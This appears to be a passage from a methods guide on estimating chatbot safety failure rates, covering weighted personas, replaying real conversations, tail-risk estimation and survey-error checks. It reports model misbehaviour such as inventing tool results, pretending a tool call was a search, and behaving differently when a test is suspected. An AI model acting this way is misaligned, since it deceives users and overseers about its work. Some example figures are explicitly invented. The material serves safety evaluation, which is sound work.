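Extrapolating from other groups is possible but risky. An evaluator could fit an MRP model to real outcomes from users in no distress or moderate distress, with the simulated failure rates as a predictor, and use it to predict the rate for users in crisis. Kim's results offer only limited support for this, because Kim removed one group at a time and the sample still contained people of the same age and the other sex. With no real users in crisis in the sample, the evaluator would have to assume that personas' errors follow the same pattern in crisis as in the other groups. A chatbot that behaves differently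 once a user mentions a plan, as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 did in MIRROR-Eval, could violate that assumption.

If none of these routes works, the evaluator can correct the estimates for groups that have real data and limit the possible error for the rest. The earlier limits on response error were 4 points for moderate distress and 20 points for acute crisis. Together, errors of that size could shift the overall rate by at most 0.028 × 4 + 0.002 × 20 = 0.15 points, which is small next to the 0.61 points of standard error from the 500 ordinary users. The overall rate is therefore usable without real outcomes from anyone in crisis. But the rate for users in crisis could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, so the evaluator should report the 20% estimate as a result for personas only.

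## Checking the estimate against deployment and reporting it

A company that already runs a chatbot doesn't need to write personas to estimate how a new version will behave. It can take real conversations with the current version, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new version write the next reply, which no user sees. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they tested it at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

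### Replaying real conversations

The researchers picked user messages at random and kept each conversation up to that point, without identifying details. Since every message was equally likely to be picked, the results are rates per reply, and heavy users count for more. A language model with fixed instructions then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from unsafe help with self-harm to false claims of having finished a task. After each release, they applied the same checks to real conversations with the new version.

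They compared the forecasts with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts from real use that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases that both methods covered, the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one version to the next. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the usual test predicted seven (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremism, where it found no misbehaviour in any version and so could not predict a change. Over all 27 changes, including small ones, replay was right 20 times and the usual test 16 times.

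Replay was less successful at predicting the size of the rates. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their final forecasts after the release but before looking at the real rates. They compared these forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they had changed less.

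| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

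In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as forecast, whereas the old rate would have been off by a factor of only three. The old rate was also the better forecast for emotional dependence, delusions and self-harm, the three categories closest to the mental health persona tests.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A faithful replay would reproduce the real rates, but this one did not in the worst categories. Most of the largest errors therefore came from technical differences between the replay system and ChatGPT rather than changes in what users wrote. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

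Replay also makes it harder for a chatbot to recognise a test. A detector labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. The conventional tests ranged from mathematics exams to tests for deception, but none included simulated users in distress. Because a chatbot that suspects a test may behave differently, an evaluator should run a similar detector on persona conversations.

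### Using and weighting public logs

Because outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two versions would do better, which is better than guessing but well short of reliable. Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps identify deception. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

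An outside researcher could try to improve on this by weighting the public conversations. In the WildChat data described earlier, 5.93% of queries involve sexual content. Suppose the true share for a current chatbot is 2%, and the chatbot fails on 1.5% of these queries and 0.02% of all others. (Apart from the 5.93%, these figures are invented.) The unweighted failure rate is 0.108%, and poststratification reduces it to

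0.02 × 1.5% + 0.98 × 0.02% = 0.050%

Weighting by topic would not correct for changes in how people write about each topic. It also can't supply conversations about products that did not exist when volunteers contributed to the log.

### What replay and personas each reach

| | Replay | Weighted personas |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the result represents | Recent users whose conversations the company can use | Any population with a table of shares |
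| New products and missing groups | Out of reach | Possible, with suitable personas |
| Length of the test | One new reply | A whole conversation |
| Main costs | Access to logs and privacy protection | Writing and checking personas, finding shares, simulating both sides |
| Main weakness | Leaves out some users and later turns | Personas may behave unlike people |

A replay leaves out anyone missing from its logs. OpenAI's replay excluded users who don't allow the company to use their data for improving models, as well as Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People discussing something very private may be especially likely to choose a temporary chat. If so, the replay would include too few of them. Weighting could correct their share only if some remained in the logs and the company knew how many were missing.

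The earlier part of each replayed conversation also comes from the old version. If the new version gradually encourages dependence over 20 replies and the old version did not, a single new reply added to an old conversation may look harmless. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but testing one reply at a time could still miss harms that build up slowly. Personas can test the whole conversation, provided they react to the chatbot as people would.

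A company can combine the two methods by using its logs in three ways. It can count current conversations to get the population shares. It can also use replayed conversations as a calibration sample, comparing the new version's reply to a real user with its reply to a matching persona at the same point. This works even for past conversations with people in crisis, because nobody sees the new reply. However, it measures the personas' error for only one reply. After release, the company can compare the forecast with what happened. It should reserve separate conversations for this check.

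### Estimating very rare harms

If a chatbot gives a certain harmful reply once in every 10 million replies, a replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of finding it. A service that sends 2 billion replies a day would give that harmful reply about 200 times a day.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a tester can miss by asking each question once. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

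Repeating every question 10,000 times is expensive, so the researchers made an unsafe copy of each model by altering its internal activity. The copy gives harmful answers much more often. They then weighted each of its answers to recover the original model's risk:

estimated risk = average of *h* × *p* / *q*

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, *p* is the probability that the original model would write that exact answer, and *q* is the probability that the unsafe copy would. Suppose 100 of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, and the copy was 2,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. The estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. If we sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful. Like weighting a stress test, the method oversamples rare cases and then reduces their weight. In Angell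 and colleagues' experiments, it matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the system. For Phi-4, a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated risk of about one in a million, but its riskiest rewording had a risk of 19%.

Arithmetic partly explains such large changes. On the log-odds scale, a shift of 3 raises a risk of 50% to 95%, which is less than double. The same shift raises a risk of one in 10,000 to about one in 500, a twentyfold increase. A rewording that makes a model somewhat less inclined to refuse can therefore multiply a risk that starts close to zero.

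Personas that are all typical of their cell can miss failures caused by unusual wording, as in the earlier example, but varied personas can miss them too. If one of 25 equally common wordings has a 19% risk of failure and the others have almost none, a test with one conversation per wording has an 81% chance of finding no failures.

With risk estimates for many requests, a tester can also forecast the worst case. If a share *s* of requests carries a risk above some threshold, the chance of meeting at least one in *n* new requests is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With *s* at 0.1% and *n* at 1,000, this is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated the distribution of risks from 30% of the reworded requests and found that it accurately predicted the worst cases among the rest. The forecast is reliable only if new requests come from the same distribution, so it can't cover a new kind of user.

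Their method requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers don't have for commercial chatbots. It also relies on an automated judge and covers only single replies. The researchers propose extending it to whole conversations with a simulated user, but the result would depend on how realistically that user behaved.

### Following errors from population to result

Survey statisticians have a framework called total survey error for checking each stage of a survey, from choosing the population to calculating the result. AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, uses it to assess AI in surveys. Sen, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) extend it to answers from language models in *Total Simulated Survey Error*. The same approach puts the errors of a persona test in this order:

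| Stage | Possible error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the population | No personas for some users | Cell support |
| Weighting | Wrong or outdated shares | Weighted against unweighted result |
| Simulating users | Personas behave unlike people | Second simulator; removal of persona details |
| Scoring | The judge misses or invents failures | Second judge |
| Modelling | Poor predictions for cells with little data | Held-out group |
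| The whole test | Errors from several stages add up or cancel | Real outcomes |

### Seven checks on one evaluation

Suppose a company tests version 4 of a chatbot on 1,200 adult personas, with one conversation each. (All the results of this evaluation are invented.)

| Distress | Share of conversations | Personas | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| Moderate | 2.8% | 300 | 18 | 6% |
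| Acute crisis | 0.2% | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The evaluator first checks cell support by counting the distinct personas in each cell and comparing them with the users they represent. A cell fails if it has users but no personas, or too few personas to be informative. Here, the test includes nobody under 18, so the evaluator restricts the target population to adults.

The weighted rate is 1.18%, compared with a plain average of 7.0%. They differ so much because the company deliberately included many personas in distress, so the gap is not a fault. A conclusion would be suspect if it depended on uncertain shares. Doubling the shares of both distressed groups raises the weighted rate only to 1.36%, so the overall result passes this check. It would fail if a similar change reversed the ranking of two chatbots.

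With a second simulator, the failure rates are 1.2%, 9% and 12%. The weighted rate changes little, from 1.18% to 1.41%. But the rate for users in crisis falls from 20% to 12%, which is more than chance would usually explain. The evaluator therefore has to report both figures.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six language models with survey answers from 12 countries and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six, so agreement between the models would have been weak evidence that they were right. Disagreement between them was more useful for spotting bad comparisons between two countries than bad estimates for one, because an error that affects both countries equally cancels out. Even so, 63.7% of the comparisons with a clear verdict were off by more than 10 percentage points, and setting aside the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement only reduced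 this to 54.8%.

A second judge then scores the original conversations. It flags 12 conversations with users in no distress, including the six that the first judge flagged. The six extra flags would raise the weighted rate from 1.18% to about 2.2%. Clinicians read those six conversations and find them harmless, so the evaluator keeps the first judge's figure. When failures are rare, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations can double the estimate. The check fails if the judges disagree and nobody can tell which is right.

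The choice of judge can affect scores more than the wording of prompts does. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three judges. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in scores, and disagreement about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of prompts accounted for less than 0.5%.

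The evaluator also reruns the test with some persona details removed. If removing a detail used in the weighting hardly changes the results, the simulated users may not reflect that detail. Here, removing the personas' ages makes no detectable difference, so the company can't use this test to compare younger and older adults. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) found that models could combine only one or two dimensions of an identity at once, so many details in a long persona may have little effect.

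An enormous effect from one persona detail is also a warning. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), simulated medical specialists reviewed the same patient record. The link between their profession and their main concern, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.93 with persona descriptions and 0.06 without them. This shows that the descriptions drove the result, but it doesn't show that real specialists differ so neatly. In another of their studies, removing the personas reversed which revision of a client contract was more popular, although the prompts differed in other ways too.

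Removing details can also show how much a simulation depends on a few of them. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, withholding the three most influential of 31 details removed about half the variation the persona had explained. An evaluator who gets a similar result should check whether those details matter as much to real users.

For the held-out check, the evaluator hides one group and predicts its failure rate from the others, as Kim did with the Korean survey. Suppose the model assumes that each step up in distress adds the same amount to the log-odds of failure. Given the rates for users in no distress and in crisis, it predicts 4.8% for moderate distress, close to the observed 6%. Given the rates for no distress and moderate distress, it predicts 29% for users in crisis, well above the observed 20%. The model can therefore estimate the rate for a group that falls between two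 others, but it can't be trusted to predict the rate for a more extreme group.

The last check compares the forecast with real outcomes. The company releases version 4 to a small random share of adult users, and clinicians read 500 random conversations with users who show no distress. They find failures in ten (2%), compared with five (1%) for matching personas. Replacing the simulated rate for this group with the real one gives an overall estimate of 2.15%, as in the earlier example with the same rates.

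Chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.7%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 500 real conversations. The evaluator has no real outcomes for the moderate distress and crisis groups, so it applies the earlier limits on response error to them (4 and 20 percentage points, respectively). This widens the range to 1.0% to 3.9%. If the real rate had been far outside the forecast range, the evaluator would have had to find and correct the error before using the personas again.

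### A model report

Hou and Wang list the choices that define a simulation, including the exact model release, instructions, language, output settings and treatment of refusals. An evaluator should fix these choices in advance and report every version tried. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compares 66 configurations in one study, varying the model, its settings, the prompt and the information about each respondent. With that many options, an evaluator could easily pick one that gives a favourable result, even unintentionally.

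A report on the hypothetical evaluation could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does a conversation with version 4 contain at least one harmful reply? |
| Target population | Conversations in English with adults, October 2026 |
| Source of shares | Random sample of October logs; clinicians checked the distress labels |
| Left out | Under-18s, other languages, temporary chats, business accounts |
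| Personas | 1,200, one conversation each; 600 in no distress, 300 in moderate distress, 300 in crisis |
| Simulators | Two named model releases; full instructions and settings attached; up to 20 turns |
| Refusals to play the user | Nine, all for crisis personas; replaced with new personas in the same cell |
| Judges | Two named model releases with the same scoring guide; clinicians settled disagreements among users in no distress |
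| Persona results | None 1%, moderate 6%, crisis 20%; plain average 7.0%, weighted 1.18% (standard error 0.40 points) |
| Second simulator | None 1.2%, moderate 9%, crisis 12%; weighted 1.41% |
| Persona details removed | No detectable effect of age |
| Held-out groups | Moderate distress predicted well; crisis overestimated by 9 points |
| Real outcomes | 10 failures in 500 random conversations with users in no distress, during a limited release |
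| Final estimate | 2.15%, range 1.0–3.9%, including chance and the stated limits on response error |
| Comparison with version 3 | Same crisis personas, simulator and judge: version 3 failed 33%, version 4 failed 20% |
| Not measured | Real outcomes for users in moderate distress or crisis; harm that builds up over several conversations |
| Configurations tried | Three; results for all of them attached |

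The report should include the nine refusals because they may have removed the most severe cases. It should also explain what the range covers. A reader could easily overlook, for example, that the intervals in Zhu and colleagues' studies measure variation within the simulation and exclude any difference between simulated and real users.

### Wording the claims

The same results can support a careful claim and appear to support a much broader one.

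| The evidence permits | The evidence does not permit |
|---|---|
| "We estimate that about 2% of adult conversations in English contain a harmful reply (range 1.0–3.9%)." | "98% of users never receive a harmful reply." |
| "The estimated rate is below 5%." | "The rate is below 2%." |
| "Version 4 failed 20% of crisis personas with one simulator and 12% with another." | "Version 4 harms 12–20% of people in crisis." |
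| "Version 4 failed fewer of the same crisis personas than version 3." | "Version 4 is safer for people in crisis." |
| "We did not test users under 18." | "Version 4 is suitable for teenagers." |
| "We found no detectable effect of age in the simulation." | "Version 4 treats adults of all ages equally well." |

The claim about 98% of users confuses users with conversations.

Each claim should also state the chatbot version and the dates. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week within one version than from one version to the next. OpenAI was changing ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks, so an estimate from October may be out of date by November even if the model has the same name.
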